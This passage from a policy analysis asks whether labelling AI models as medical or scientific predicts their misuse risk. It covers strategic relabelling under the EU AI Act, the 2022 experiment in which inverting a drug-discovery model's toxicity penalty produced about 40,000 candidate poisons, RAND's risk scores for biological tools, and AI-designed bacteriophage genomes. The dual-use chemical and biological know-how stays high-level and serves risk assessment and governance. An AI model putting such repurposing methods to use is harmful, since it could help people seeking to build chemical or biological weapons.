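Developers' purposes also change, which makes the EU's "sole purpose" test for research hard to apply. Meszaros and colleagues imagine a hospital team that starts building a system to detect melanoma in patients but finishes it purely as a research tool. They can't tell from the Act whether that system is exempt. They add that even honest developers often can't judge early on whether their research will have commercial uses.

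A developer's purpose affects what a model can do because it determines the training data, the inputs and the outputs. The argument against the label goes too far if it ignores this. A malicious user can't simply turn a rainfall model into a weapons adviser, and Wang and colleagues observe that putting a task-specific model to a new use generally means rebuilding it from scratch. The argument is much stronger for models that users can adapt with a little extra training, especially if the weights are open. The relevant evidence is how much work it takes to get a harmful ability from a model compared with getting it another way.

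The argument also applies to accidents, because a hospital may use a model on patients very different from those its developer had in mind. It has little relevance to loss of control.

### Strategic labelling

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses two cases to predict how companies will respond to the EU AI Act. In the first, Chrysler designed one of its 2001 vehicles so that the distance between the wheels made it a "light truck", a category with easier environmental rules than passenger cars. Because imported light trucks were taxed, the company imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then tore out the rear seats, which made them trucks again. In the second, Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research.

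Complying with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, according to some estimates, while a new label costs almost nothing. If regulators can't easily verify the label, some developers will adopt it to get the exemption. The exempt group will then include models that weren't in it when researchers measured the group's risk.

In the invented example used earlier, 10 of 1,000 medical models and 20 of 1,000 other models are hazardous. If 200 typical models from the second group were relabelled as medical, four of them would be hazardous, and the rate among medical models would rise only from 1% to about 1.2%.

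But developers who expect to fail the checks have the most to gain from avoiding them. If 10 of the 200 are hazardous, the medical group has 20 hazardous models out of 1,200 (1.7%), and the rest have 10 out of 800 (1.25%). The medical label now indicates higher risk, and two-thirds of the hazardous models go unchecked, up from one-third.

This argument applies to all three kinds of harm, because a mislabelled model could be of any kind, including a general-purpose agent. It is mostly a prediction so far, and Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there is little documented avoidance of the Act. The research exemption is also strict in places. Meszaros and colleagues read it as excluding a university that buys a company's lung-cancer system and uses it only for research.

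When a label brings extra duties, companies instead have an incentive to avoid it. The Act treats education as a high-risk field, so Yew and colleagues expect some companies to present educational products as general-purpose AI.

Developers can game other proxies too. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to exploit ambiguities in how regulators count compute. But a developer who can't find such an ambiguity has to train with less compute, which may make the model worse, whereas relabelling may require only a new product description. Regulators could measure relabelling by auditing a random sample of the models that claim an exemption, and by checking whether developers described similar models differently before the exemption existed.

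### Breadth

The label "medicine" covers a model that finds tumours in scans, a chatbot that answers patients' questions, a model that designs proteins and a laboratory robot that chooses its own experiments. Their risks differ for every kind of harm: the chatbot may give bad advice, the protein model may help a malicious user, and the robot acts with the least supervision. If hazards vary more within a label than between labels, a regulator who relies on the label will be too strict with many models and too lenient with others.

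Even a label for a single topic within biology can be too broad. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares two reports on biological misuse, from the US National Academies and RAND, that examined the subject from different perspectives. One only briefly discusses general-purpose models and scientific chatbots. People who disagree about whether "biological AI" is dangerous may have different models in mind.

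However, a category can be useful even when its members vary. Car insurers charge by age even though some 19-year-olds drive very carefully. This works because the careful drivers' premiums help pay for the reckless drivers' crashes. But in a group of exempt AI models, a thousand harmless models do nothing to offset the damage from one very dangerous model.

Narrower labels would help, because "global weather forecasting" may be uniform enough for an exemption even if "climate and life sciences" is not. To find out, researchers would have to score models from several fields on the same scale and compare the spread within each field with the differences between fields.

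### Combination

An AI agent may be able to combine models that each seem harmless on inspection into a system that can do what none of them can do alone. For example, one model might propose designs, another predict which of them will work, and a third control laboratory equipment, with the agent passing results from one to the next. A rule that exempts each model separately could therefore exempt a hazardous system.

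The optimistic case for tools also centers on combining narrow parts into a capable whole. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that developers can best build broad abilities by combining well-focused ones, and that a collection of focused AI services need not behave like a single agent with its own goals. That would make loss of control less likely. But Drexler also warned that these services could empower bad actors and help people build dangerous agents. Aguirre likewise recommends composite systems, provided people can monitor and control the whole.

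*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap, concludes that dual-use risk is concentrated where capable agents are combined with automated laboratories, because automation that helps legitimate researchers also makes misuse easier. Accidents are also a concern when nobody checks for mistakes before a machine acts.

Combining tools is hard because errors accumulate. Aguirre gives the example of a 20-step task in which each step is 97% reliable. The chance of completing it is 0.97^20, or about 54%. Agents can improve on that by checking their intermediate results and changing their plans, as King describes. Wang and colleagues think the physical barriers to biological weapons probably remain even when AI makes the information easier to obtain, although automated laboratories might lower some of them.

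The argument also doesn't show that regulators have to check every component. They could check the agent and the laboratory and leave the protein model alone. That would be sensible for systems that a company controls, but it wouldn't work if anyone could download the parts and connect them. The most useful experiment would give the same task to an agent alone, to people with only the specialised tool, and to an agent with the tool.

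### What each side predicts

The two sides expect different results from the same studies.

| Evidence | If the label justifies an exemption | If the critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of specialised models | Few are hazardous, and those could do only limited harm | Many are hazardous, or a few could do severe harm |
| Trials and laboratory tests | Little uplift over existing resources | Clear uplift from at least some models |
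| Models trained without sensitive data | Dangerous abilities fall and useful ones remain | Both fall together |
| Models from several fields, scored on one scale | Hazard differs mostly between fields | Hazard differs mostly within fields |
| Agents with specialised tools | The tools add little to what the agent can do alone | The combination can do things that neither could do alone |
| Labels after an exemption begins | Developers describe their models much as before | Hazardous models move into the exempt field |

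Both sides expect people to keep control of a model that only predicts the weather or the shape of a protein, so a good record of control over such models is no evidence about misuse. One misused medical model wouldn't refute the label's defenders, because they can accept a few failures if the harm is small. They would find it much harder to explain even one exempt model that could contribute to a pandemic, if an ordinary check would have caught the risk.

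## The 2022 drug-discovery demonstration

In March 2022, Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published a short commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* describing how a commercial AI model for finding medicines had produced a long list of likely poisons.

Urbina and Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina that looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. Lentzos researched science and international security at King's College London. Invernizzi worked at Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

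Every two years Spiez Laboratory holds a conference on new technologies that might affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. Urbina told Chemistry World that the conference is meant to keep people who work on defence from being surprised by a technology that came out a few months earlier. In 2020 the company was invited to talk about how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

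The company's model proposes new molecules and normally marks down any that it predicts to be toxic. For the talk, the company reversed that preference, and in under six hours the model listed about 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. Many of the others were new, and the model predicted that some of these would be more toxic than one of the deadliest chemical weapons. Urbina and Ekins were uncomfortable with this result and stopped there, without using the computer to narrow down the list or making or testing any of the molecules.

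### The same label throughout

The model's makers and medical purpose were the same before and after the experiment, so a regulator who classified it by field would have labelled it "drug discovery" both times.

The label doesn't predict the risk, whether or not the reversed version counts as a separate model. If it does, it was far more hazardous than the original, even though the two shared a label and almost everything else. If it doesn't, the model was hazardous from the start, which is more worrying because the people who knew it best had overlooked the danger.

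"The thought had never previously struck us," the authors admitted, in a passage quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Even the company's earlier work on dangerous pathogens and toxins had not led them to consider the danger. This is a problem for any rule that relies on developers to describe their own models, since an honest developer will leave out a danger that never occurred to it.

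Urbina told Chemistry World that he had looked for guidelines on the ethical use of machine learning in chemistry and found none. Shahar Avin, who studies risk at the University of Cambridge, was less surprised by the result than by how much it shocked the field. Avin thought anyone with good toxicity data should have tried this as a routine test for misuse.

The case is also an example of how protective and harmful knowledge overlap. Scientific American reports that the company had earlier used the same software to look for drugs that can help people with Alzheimer's disease by acting on the same target in the body as some chemical weapons.

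Poisons can also turn out to be medicines. Chris Bassil's essay for Asimov Press, *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, recounts how researchers studying soldiers exposed to a poison gas noticed that it affected the soldiers' blood cells, which made it a promising treatment for some blood cancers. Bassil asks how many future medicines might be among the company's 40,000 candidates. Nobody knows, but if one list can contain both medicines and weapons, knowing the field of the model that produced it doesn't help distinguish them.

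Compute thresholds would probably have missed this model as well. The company ran the experiment on a 2015 Mac. A computer that performs a trillion operations a second would perform about 3 × 10^19 in a year of continuous use, roughly a three-thousandth of the 10^23 FLOP in the EU's test for general-purpose models. The company may have trained the original model on faster machines, but a small firm's molecule generator is unlikely to have come close to that threshold. The model also produced molecules rather than language, so it would not have met the test's other condition.

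### How much danger did the list represent?

Several chemists and weapons experts thought the demonstration proved less than the headlines suggested. Their objections are mostly about risk and uplift, and some are strong.

The model only predicted toxicity. The press statement from King's College London describes the output as "molecules that were highly toxic", but nobody had shown this for any of the new molecules, and Urbina himself expected some false positives. Chris von Csefalvay, who writes about computational chemistry, replied to the commentary a month later in *A different shade of grey* (2022). He points out that many drug candidates look excellent early on and then fail in clinical trials or prove impractical to manufacture. He expected nearly all of the predicted poisons to be useless in practice for similar reasons.

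Lisa Jarvis, a columnist who covers the drug industry, argued in The Japan Times (2022) that AI had not yet proved good at inventing new drugs and so was unlikely to invent new kinds of weapons. She thought the immediate risk was "likely minimal". Her argument made sense in 2022 but is weaker now, because AI has become much better at designing molecules.

The best reply to this objection is that the list included known chemical weapons, which are certainly toxic. The model generated them even though they weren't in the company's training data. Urbina took this as a sign that the model had learned what matters for this type of toxicity.

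That is fairly good evidence about the list as a whole, but much weaker evidence about any one new molecule. The candidates were quite unlike most of the substances used to train the model to predict toxicity, and such predictions tend to become less reliable as molecules differ more from the training data. If 99% of the list were wrong, it would still contain 400 real poisons, but nobody could tell which ones they were without making and testing the candidates.

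Von Csefalvay also saw no need for new chemical weapons, because the old ones are lethal enough. A weapon needs many properties besides toxicity, and the demonstration didn't select for those. He added that existing antidotes should work just as well against new agents of the same type. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist at the University of Tennessee who writes about scientific ethics, told Chemistry World that good chemists had long been designing new molecules, and he doubted that even more toxic compounds would make "any qualitative difference".

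A new chemical could still be harder for authorities to recognise, since part of the international control system relies on lists of known substances. But the treaty itself bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. Von Csefalvay accepts that a few kinds of new agent would interest an attacker, but says the models of the time were no help in finding them. The demonstration didn't test that claim. On the evidence available in 2022, I expect an attacker would have gained very little from the demonstration's list of chemicals.

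Making a weapon is also much harder than designing one. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that such programmes have shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* gives a Soviet example. The institute that designed one biological weapon sent samples and detailed instructions to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the factory took five years to produce it. The staff needed scientists from the institute to work beside them, and then three more years of experiments to adapt the process to the site. Living agents are unusually sensitive to handling, so the example may overstate the difficulty of making chemical weapons, but chemists need hands-on skill too.

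The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty banning these weapons. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by its expert advisers, agrees that practical skill, equipment and access to materials have historically held back illicit production. It finds that software can now do some of the planning, and that automated laboratories, still most common in advanced research, may reduce the need for human expertise. The barrier remains because planning is only one part of production, but it is probably lower than when the critics wrote in 2022.

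The last objection is that experts ran the experiment, and a novice with the same software might have achieved nothing. The experts had built the model, understood toxicity, and could recognise a known weapon on the list. They accepted that causing significant harm this way still takes some knowledge of chemistry or toxicology.

But the necessary expertise isn't rare. Hundreds of companies use AI to look for drugs. Von Csefalvay calls the demonstration "trivial genius", because almost anyone who had worked in computational drug design already knew it was possible. He is criticizing the fuss over it, but his point also implies that many people could have done the same thing.

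The demonstration did not measure uplift, because the company had no comparison group of chemists who tried the same task with older software or a library. It shows a hazard, but the critics have good reasons to think the risk in 2022 was low.

### What the authors withheld and recommended

The authors left details of their method out of the commentary, though the peer reviewers could see them. They shared more about the experiment in a later paper. They also followed the commentary with a letter, *A teachable moment for dual-use* (2022).

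The researchers recommended that developers offer models through an online service, which would let developers control how people use them, and release code and data only on request. Users of the most sensitive tools might have to join a waiting list while someone checked their credentials. Ekins told Scientific American that such a service could also limit how many molecules each user generates and steer results away from toxic ones. The researchers also suggested a hotline for reporting anyone developing toxic molecules without a medical reason, and better ethical training for science and computing students. The company said it would restrict access to its own models in future.

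All of these measures would apply even to a model with an impeccable medical purpose.

Von Csefalvay thought the authors were solving a problem they hadn't shown to exist. He worried that alarming headlines would lead to rules that slow honest researchers without stopping a government or a well-funded group with its own scientists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology made weapons easier to develop.

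Von Csefalvay is right that access controls won't stop a government that can build its own model, but they could still stop less capable people, who are more likely to depend on someone else's. Closing off data would burden honest users much more than a one-time credential check, because the field depends on sharing data. Urbina strongly supports open data and acknowledged that the problem is difficult for that reason. Jarvis mentions that Connor Coley, a professor at MIT, suggested a compromise in which the public could use some models but not change the code.

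### What governments and professional bodies did

The researchers briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on their findings. In October 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the government's standards agency, NIST, asked the public for advice on developing chemical and biological models responsibly. Its notice, *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), treats these models as a category that needs attention. That category includes drug-discovery models, however good their purpose, so here, as in President Biden's executive order, a model's field is a reason for more scrutiny. But the notice didn't require developers to do anything.

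OPCW's scientific advisers recommended in 2018, well before the demonstration, that it keep assessing AI. In June 2022 they held a workshop that covered drug discovery among other uses. OPCW's Director-General announced a working group on AI in July 2024, after a meeting with outside experts that April. The group had 15 members and worked throughout 2025.

Its report, published in March 2026, describes the 2022 demonstration as an illustration of dual use and makes 16 recommendations. One is that OPCW should keep a list of companies that sell or give away AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to tools anyone can use without verification. Another is that it should draw up warning signs of misuse for national authorities. The group also discusses checking users' identities, screening their requests and testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. OPCW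 has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so it can encourage companies to adopt these safeguards but can't require them to.

The group also suggests that the OPCW could use similar AI tools to identify dangerous chemicals before an attacker does. That may be a sensible precaution, but a model built for this entirely protective purpose would output a list of possible weapons. It would therefore need very careful protection, even though the label "chemical defence" would be accurate.

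In *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (2026), Germany's deputy representative to the OPCW welcomed the recommendations and the creation of an AI adviser post, and said that Germany looked forward to "concrete steps". Four years after the demonstration, much of the international response had still not gone beyond recommendations.

Kovac had called for chemical societies to strengthen their codes of ethics, and the authors wanted companies to agree on a code of conduct inspired by the Hague Ethical Guidelines, an existing set of principles for responsible chemistry. According to OPCW, the US National Academies held a workshop in 2025 where journal editors and professional societies discussed the risks of publishing computer models of biological systems. The working group still lists partnerships with AI developers, chemists and publishers as something for OPCW to build.

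It's hard to know how much of this activity the demonstration caused. The OPCW was already interested, and ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made governments pay far more attention to AI of every kind.

### What one case can establish

The chemical synthesis chapter of OPCW's report gives the 2022 demonstration as its only example of a repurposed medical model. Jarvis mentions an older experiment in which researchers at Northwestern University used an algorithm to suggest new ways of making known chemical weapons, but that algorithm planned chemical production and wasn't a medical model. Published cases are a poor guide to the total number, because attackers have no reason to publish and a company that repeated the experiment privately might keep quiet to protect its reputation.

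The demonstration refutes the claim that medical models cannot be hazardous, but it shows less about how bad the worst case could be. Chemical weapons can kill many people, but they don't spread from person to person as some biological agents do, so a model that helps design poisons could do less harm at worst than one that could contribute to a pandemic.

The demonstration also doesn't show how common hazardous medical models are. Even if the conference organisers had chosen a developer at random from everyone building medical models, one success in one attempt would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of hazardous models as low as 5%. They instead invited a company that specialised in predicting toxicity, so the true rate could easily be lower.

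## Surveys that score specialised biological tools for misuse risk

The best evidence on how common hazardous models are within a beneficial field comes from the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, a 2025 survey by Webster and colleagues for RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Scientists use these kinds of tools to find drugs, design vaccines and deliver gene therapy, so nearly all the tools surveyed could carry a beneficial domain label. Webster and colleagues still judged almost a quarter of the leading tools to be of high concern.

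### How the index scores a tool

The survey sorts tools by what they do into eight categories, which Zakaria (2026) lists in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for RAND Europe. The explanations below draw partly on a later survey that adapted the same categories, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models.

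- Protein engineering, such as designing a protein that attaches to a chosen target
- Small biomolecule design, which includes much of the AI used to find drugs
- Viral vector design, for the modified viruses that carry gene therapies into cells
- Genetic modification and genome design
- Immune system modelling and vaccine design
- Prediction of pathogens' properties, such as resistance to drugs
- Prediction of how pathogens interact with their hosts
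- Experimental design, simulation and automation

The model in the 2022 demonstration would belong in the second category.

Webster and colleagues found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and selected 57 of the most advanced, about one in twenty, for detailed scoring. (*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives a slightly lower total of 1,107, which makes little difference to anything below.)

They scored each of the 57 tools on two scales. One measures "misuse-relevant capabilities", meaning what the tool can do that might help someone cause harm. The other measures maturity and availability, or roughly how well developed the tool is and how easily people can get it. A composite score then puts each tool into one of three groups. Red tools are of high concern and amber tools need a case-by-case follow-up, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The remaining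 tools need no immediate action, though this doesn't mean they are safe.

The capability scale comes close to measuring hazard. Adding availability brings the composite score closer to measuring risk, but neither scale covers how many people want to cause harm or whether they could do the laboratory work.

### What the scores mean for the broad label

Of the 57 tools, 13 were red (23%), 15 were amber (26%) and 29 needed no immediate action (51%).

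Every tool has the label "biology", so the label can't separate the 13 tools of high concern from the 29 that didn't need checks yet. A regulator who treated it as a sign of low risk would have overlooked the 13. Treating it as a sign of high risk would have caught them, but would also have meant imposing checks on the other 29.

Webster and colleagues selected the 57 tools because they were advanced, and an advanced tool is probably more useful to an attacker than a mediocre one. The 23% figure should therefore not be read as the share of all biological AI that is dangerous. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026), a paper on how to review such models before developers build them, finds that most biological models so far pose no substantial risks.

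If the survey's scores are right, they give a lower limit for the share of red and amber tools among those it found. If none of the 1,074 unscored tools needed action, the 13 red tools would be 1.1% of the total, and the red and amber tools together would be 2.5%. The true share of red tools could be much higher. If one in twenty of the unscored tools were also red, there would be about 54 more, over four times the 13 among the 57 finalists, and red tools would make up about 6% of the total.

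Even the lower limit of 1.1% matters for an exemption. At that rate, a regulator would check 87 tools, on average, to find one red one. By the earlier rule, checking the whole group is worthwhile if catching a red tool prevents, on average, more than 87 times as much harm as one check costs. That condition seems easy to meet for a first review of a tool's published description, because the review costs little and some of the possible harms in biology are very large. Full laboratory testing of all 1,131 tools would be harder to justify. Among the finalists, the researchers found about one red tool for every four they scored.

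These figures are an even weaker guide to medicine as a whole, because none of the eight categories covers AI that reads X-rays, predicts how long patients will stay in hospital or writes up doctors' notes. Such models can injure patients if they fail, but there is little reason to expect them to help someone make a weapon. Including them would lower the share of red tools under the label "medicine", perhaps by a lot, but would not remove any of the 13 red tools.

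### The red tools were mostly open

Bengio and colleagues report that 8 of the 13 red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. Zakaria points out that developers can't recall a tool once they have released it this way. A regulator who exempts a tool because of its label may therefore be unable to correct the mistake if the tool turns out to be dangerous.

The score includes availability, so an open tool is more likely to be rated red than an equally capable restricted one. We should therefore expect many red tools to be open even if openness and dangerous capability are unrelated.

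A better test compares openness with capability alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the survey found no correlation between the two. If developers were restricting the tools with the most potential for misuse, the more capable tools would be harder to get, and apparently they were not. But with only 57 tools, the researchers could easily have missed a weak relationship, because a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.26 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Open release was also normal, since 47 of the 57 tools had at least one open-source component.

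These results provide no evidence that scientists in a beneficial field recognise the more dangerous tools and handle them more carefully, as defenders of the label might hope.

### Do narrower categories predict better?

"Protein engineering" and "vaccine design" describe a tool much more precisely than "biology" does. If most of the red tools belonged to one or two of the eight categories, a regulator could check only the tools in those categories.

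There is little public evidence on this. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, say that protein engineering had more tools in need of immediate action than any other category in the index. They don't say how many such tools there were, or how many protein-engineering tools the researchers scored. Their account may not be exact, because they wrote the paper at a weekend hackathon and describe the index as having five categories, while Zakaria lists eight.

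Even if they are right, having the most red tools doesn't mean having the highest rate. Protein engineering is one of the two largest categories in Epoch AI's database, so it could have the most red tools simply because it has so many tools. The number of red tools could also be small. If each tool counts in only one category, three of the 13 red tools could be enough to give a category more than any other.

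Suppose the researchers scored about seven tools in each category. If two of the seven protein-engineering tools were red, the rate would be 29%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 71%. A category with no red tools could still have a true rate of up to about 35%. Samples this small could reveal only very large differences between categories, so even a complete breakdown of the 57 tools would leave a lot of uncertainty.

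There are other reasons to think a tool's function matters. RAND says that several tools rated red perform functions such as predicting mutations that may help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Epoch AI treats pathogen prediction as a high priority for biosecurity, although the category is fairly small. Public-health researchers want the same predictions to update vaccines before a new variant spreads.

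The narrower categories also have unclear boundaries. Epoch AI puts large biological models with many uses, such as ESM3, in a "general-purpose" category that the index doesn't have. When Manlangit and colleagues used Epoch AI's data to study protein engineering, this categorisation left out ESM3 and its predecessor ESM-2, even though both are protein models. A rule that applied only to "protein engineering" could also miss them. Zakaria similarly argues that rigid classification schemes miss borderline cases as developers combine capabilities in new ways.

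Function is therefore a promising predictor of risk, and probably a better one than field. But the published results don't show how much better, and they don't identify a category that a regulator could safely ignore.

### How far to trust the scores

The scores are expert judgements about what someone could do with a tool, not records of harm. Experts can score a tool red even if no one has shown in a laboratory that it works for a harmful purpose.

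*We need more empirical research on biological AI model* explains that such a catalogue can record a model's size, whether its weights are public and what safeguards the developer reports, but it "cannot necessarily tell us what the model enables". Scores that rely on published descriptions could be too high or too low. Developers like to report their best results, which may make a tool look more capable than it is in ordinary use, but they may also have overlooked a dangerous use, as Urbina and colleagues had.

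This is less of a problem if the scores are used to choose which tools deserve deeper assessment, which is how Zakaria presents them. The broad conclusion also doesn't depend on every score being right. If the experts were wrong about half of the red tools, six or seven would still be red, and they would have the same label as the 29 that needed no action.

The index doesn't name the 57 tools it scores. Manlangit and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate choice to avoid giving malicious users a list of tools to look for. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means other experts can't score the same tools independently and see whether they agree.

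The survey has no comparison group outside biology, which is its biggest gap for judging whether labels predict risk. Its results show that hazard varies widely within one label, but not whether biological tools are more or less hazardous than models for engineering, finance or physics. Scoring those models on the same scale wouldn't answer that question, because the scale measures capabilities relevant to biological misuse. A model of an electricity grid would score close to zero even if it could help someone plan a blackout. A fair comparison would need a scale that measures the severity of the worst plausible harm of any kind.

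The surveys also leave out general-purpose chatbots, even though many exemptions implicitly compare specialised models with them. Zakaria argues that the two pose different threats, because a chatbot mainly gives people information, whereas a biological design tool works directly on genetic sequences and protein structures. Even if that is right, a regulator can't tell from this difference which is riskier.

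The survey also scored each tool on its own, although Zakaria warns that the risk changes fundamentally when people connect a tool to general-purpose AI or build it into an agent.

Finally, the scores are getting old, and today's leading tools are probably quite different from the 57 scored. Most of those 57 had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and developers released almost as many biological tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

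### Very few specialised models have safeguards

Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

That finding appears to come from Epoch AI. Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025) describes a database of "over 360 models", fewer than 3% of which had safeguards. The numbers differ slightly from those in Bengio and colleagues, possibly because Epoch AI kept adding models. The share is low even though Villalobos and Atanasov counted risk evaluations as safeguards and a developer needed only one measure to qualify.

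The 3% figure alone, though, is weak evidence of danger. A model that predicts whether an enzyme will survive in laundry detergent probably needs no safeguards, and if most biological models are harmless, most don't need them. Villalobos and Atanasov also found that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards. The share of red tools that have safeguards would be a more useful statistic.

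Epoch AI's newer survey, from 2026, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found documented safeguards for 3.2% of them. That share is slightly higher than in the earlier survey, but the two surveys can't show whether practice has improved because they cover different kinds of models. The newer database includes the leading general-purpose language models as well as specialised ones. Of those language models, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of all the others. The published percentages imply that about 38 models had safeguards, roughly 21 of them language models and 17 specialised. The earlier database also prioritised frontier models, while the newer one includes many obscure models.

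The actual rates may be somewhat higher. Epoch AI used a language model to extract most of the information from research papers, and people then checked every entry that reported a safeguard. These checks would catch safeguards that the language model had reported wrongly, but not ones it had missed or ones that developers had described only outside the paper. Even so, missed safeguards seem unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 95% and 1.4%.

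Epoch AI didn't assess whether the safeguards worked. About a third of the specialised models with safeguards relied on leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data. Users of an open-weight model may be able to undo this with further training.

Few developers of specialised models seem to look for dangers. Only 2.5% of the models in the database had a documented risk assessment, and 60% of those were leading language models. The rest were about a dozen specialised models, or roughly 1% of the database. Universities make most of the models in the database, and academic groups are less likely than large AI companies to have staff who work on misuse.

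These results complicate the case for lighter rules. A typical specialised model is probably less hazardous than a leading chatbot because it can do less. But if a model is labelled a "specialised scientific model", probably nobody has checked it for dangers or done anything to limit its misuse, so the minority of these models that are hazardous are likely to lack the usual protections.

An exemption could make this worse by removing one of the few reasons developers have to look for misuse risks. It could also be harmless if the developers of the most dangerous tools are among the few who already take precautions. Researchers could find out by matching the safeguards data to the index's scores, but they would need permission because neither Epoch AI's details of safeguards nor RAND Europe's list of finalists is public.

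### The Risk Index Observatory

RAND is now building the Risk Index Observatory, a successor to the index, because existing assessments are mostly static. The Observatory is meant to track new tools as they appear and score them by capability, accessibility and potential for misuse. Eventually, software will search the web for new tools, and a specialised language model will read their technical descriptions and pick out the ones experts should review first. The public will see summaries, and trusted government users will get more detail.

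As of August 2026, RAND still described the Observatory as under development and had posted no results from it on the project page. The figures of 13 red and 15 amber tools on that page come from the original index.

If it works as planned, the Observatory could fill some of the gaps in the index. Scoring several hundred tools instead of 57 would allow a much better comparison between categories. Scoring the same tools repeatedly would show whether a tool's risk changes after its developer releases the weights or somebody connects the tool to an agent. The Observatory still wouldn't show how biology compares with other fields, since it covers only biological tools.

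RAND also plans a calculator for developers. They would enter a model's characteristics and their release plans, and it would estimate the model's risk and suggest voluntary safeguards. This could help developers who have never thought about misuse, but it would be much less reliable if a developer skewed the description to get a low score. RAND says the result will not function as a safety certificate.

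## Laboratory results and safety tests of specialised biological models

The experts who rated 13 biological tools as high concern were judging what someone might do with them. Laboratory results can show what a model has done, but few published results are very relevant to misuse, and the most important one concerns viruses that are harmless to people.

### What the tools could do in early 2025

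In March 2025 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, an expert committee's review of biological AI. The Department of Defense sponsored the study, according to *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025). The committee looked at three harmful tasks and asked how much AI tools added to what people could already do.

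The simplest task was designing single molecules, such as toxins. Existing tools could do this, but the committee expected any harm to stay local.

Making an existing pathogen more harmful is much more complicated, because a pathogen's effects depend on many interactions inside the body and on how it evolves. The committee thought tools might be able to model a few specific features linked to virulence, but that there was too little data for them to do much more.

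No tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train a tool to do so. The committee considered this the most serious capability to watch for because it could contribute to an epidemic or pandemic.

A developer could label a tool for any of these tasks "medicine" or "biology". According to the committee, the worst outcome was not achievable because scientists lacked the necessary data and knowledge. That limit does not depend on a tool's purpose, so if scientists collect the data, the hazard could grow a lot while the label stays the same.

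The committee also found that AI helps most with ideas and designs, and doesn't necessarily make it easier to produce anything physically.

Because these limits could change quickly, the committee recommended an "if-then" strategy, where the government decides in advance which developments should prompt a closer look. In one of its examples, if developers build a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus that can copy itself, officials should assess whether the model could help someone develop a weapon.

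### Working viruses designed by AI

Six months later, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported that an AI model had designed complete genomes, or sets of genetic instructions, for working viruses. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. The researchers posted the study online in September 2025, and *Science* published it in August 2026.

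Researchers used Evo, a model that learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. They made 285 of its designs in the laboratory, and 16 (5.6%) produced viable viruses, according to The New York Times (2026). Some of the new viruses multiplied faster than the natural virus the researchers had based the work on.

The purpose was beneficial, since doctors hope to use bacteriophages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Some of the new viruses could kill bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus.

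The result has several limits. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* reports that the viruses are more than 90% similar to known bacteriophages. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at the University of Oxford, told The New York Times that the viruses rely on the same underlying biology as natural species. The researchers chose a very small genome that scientists have studied for almost a century, and nobody knows whether the method would work as well for other groups of viruses.

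Evolution may have helped too. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Simon Jackson of Waikato University points out that half of the working viruses had acquired mutations. The success rate is about 2.8% if we count only the viruses that had not.

Experts disagree about what this means for safety. Simon Clarke, a microbiologist at the University of Reading, thinks the study confirms that the technology to generate fitter viruses now exists. Jordi García Ojalvo of Pompeu Fabra University thinks the risk is lower than with ordinary chatbots, because scientists have to test the designs one by one and most fail.

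A low success rate protects against people who would struggle to test even one design, but it's much less of an obstacle for a professional laboratory, since this team needed only about 18 tests for each success. We can't apply that figure to viruses that infect people, for which the success rate could be far lower or zero.

### How much of the earlier finding still holds

The committee's broadest statement, that no tool could design a new virus, is out of date. The model generated whole genomes that do not exist in nature, and some of them worked. Someone could still defend the statement by arguing that a virus more than 90% similar to known ones isn't really new. Bengio and colleagues describe the work as the first genome-scale design by generative AI, but stress that the virus infects bacteria rather than humans.

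The committee also concluded, more narrowly, that people couldn't use AI tools to design and build complex systems that replicate as "transmissible biological agents with epidemic or pandemic potential" (quoted in *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology*, a 2026 commentary from the University of Virginia). The bacteriophage study doesn't contradict this conclusion, because its viruses can't infect people and the researchers didn't try to control how a disease spreads or how severe it is.

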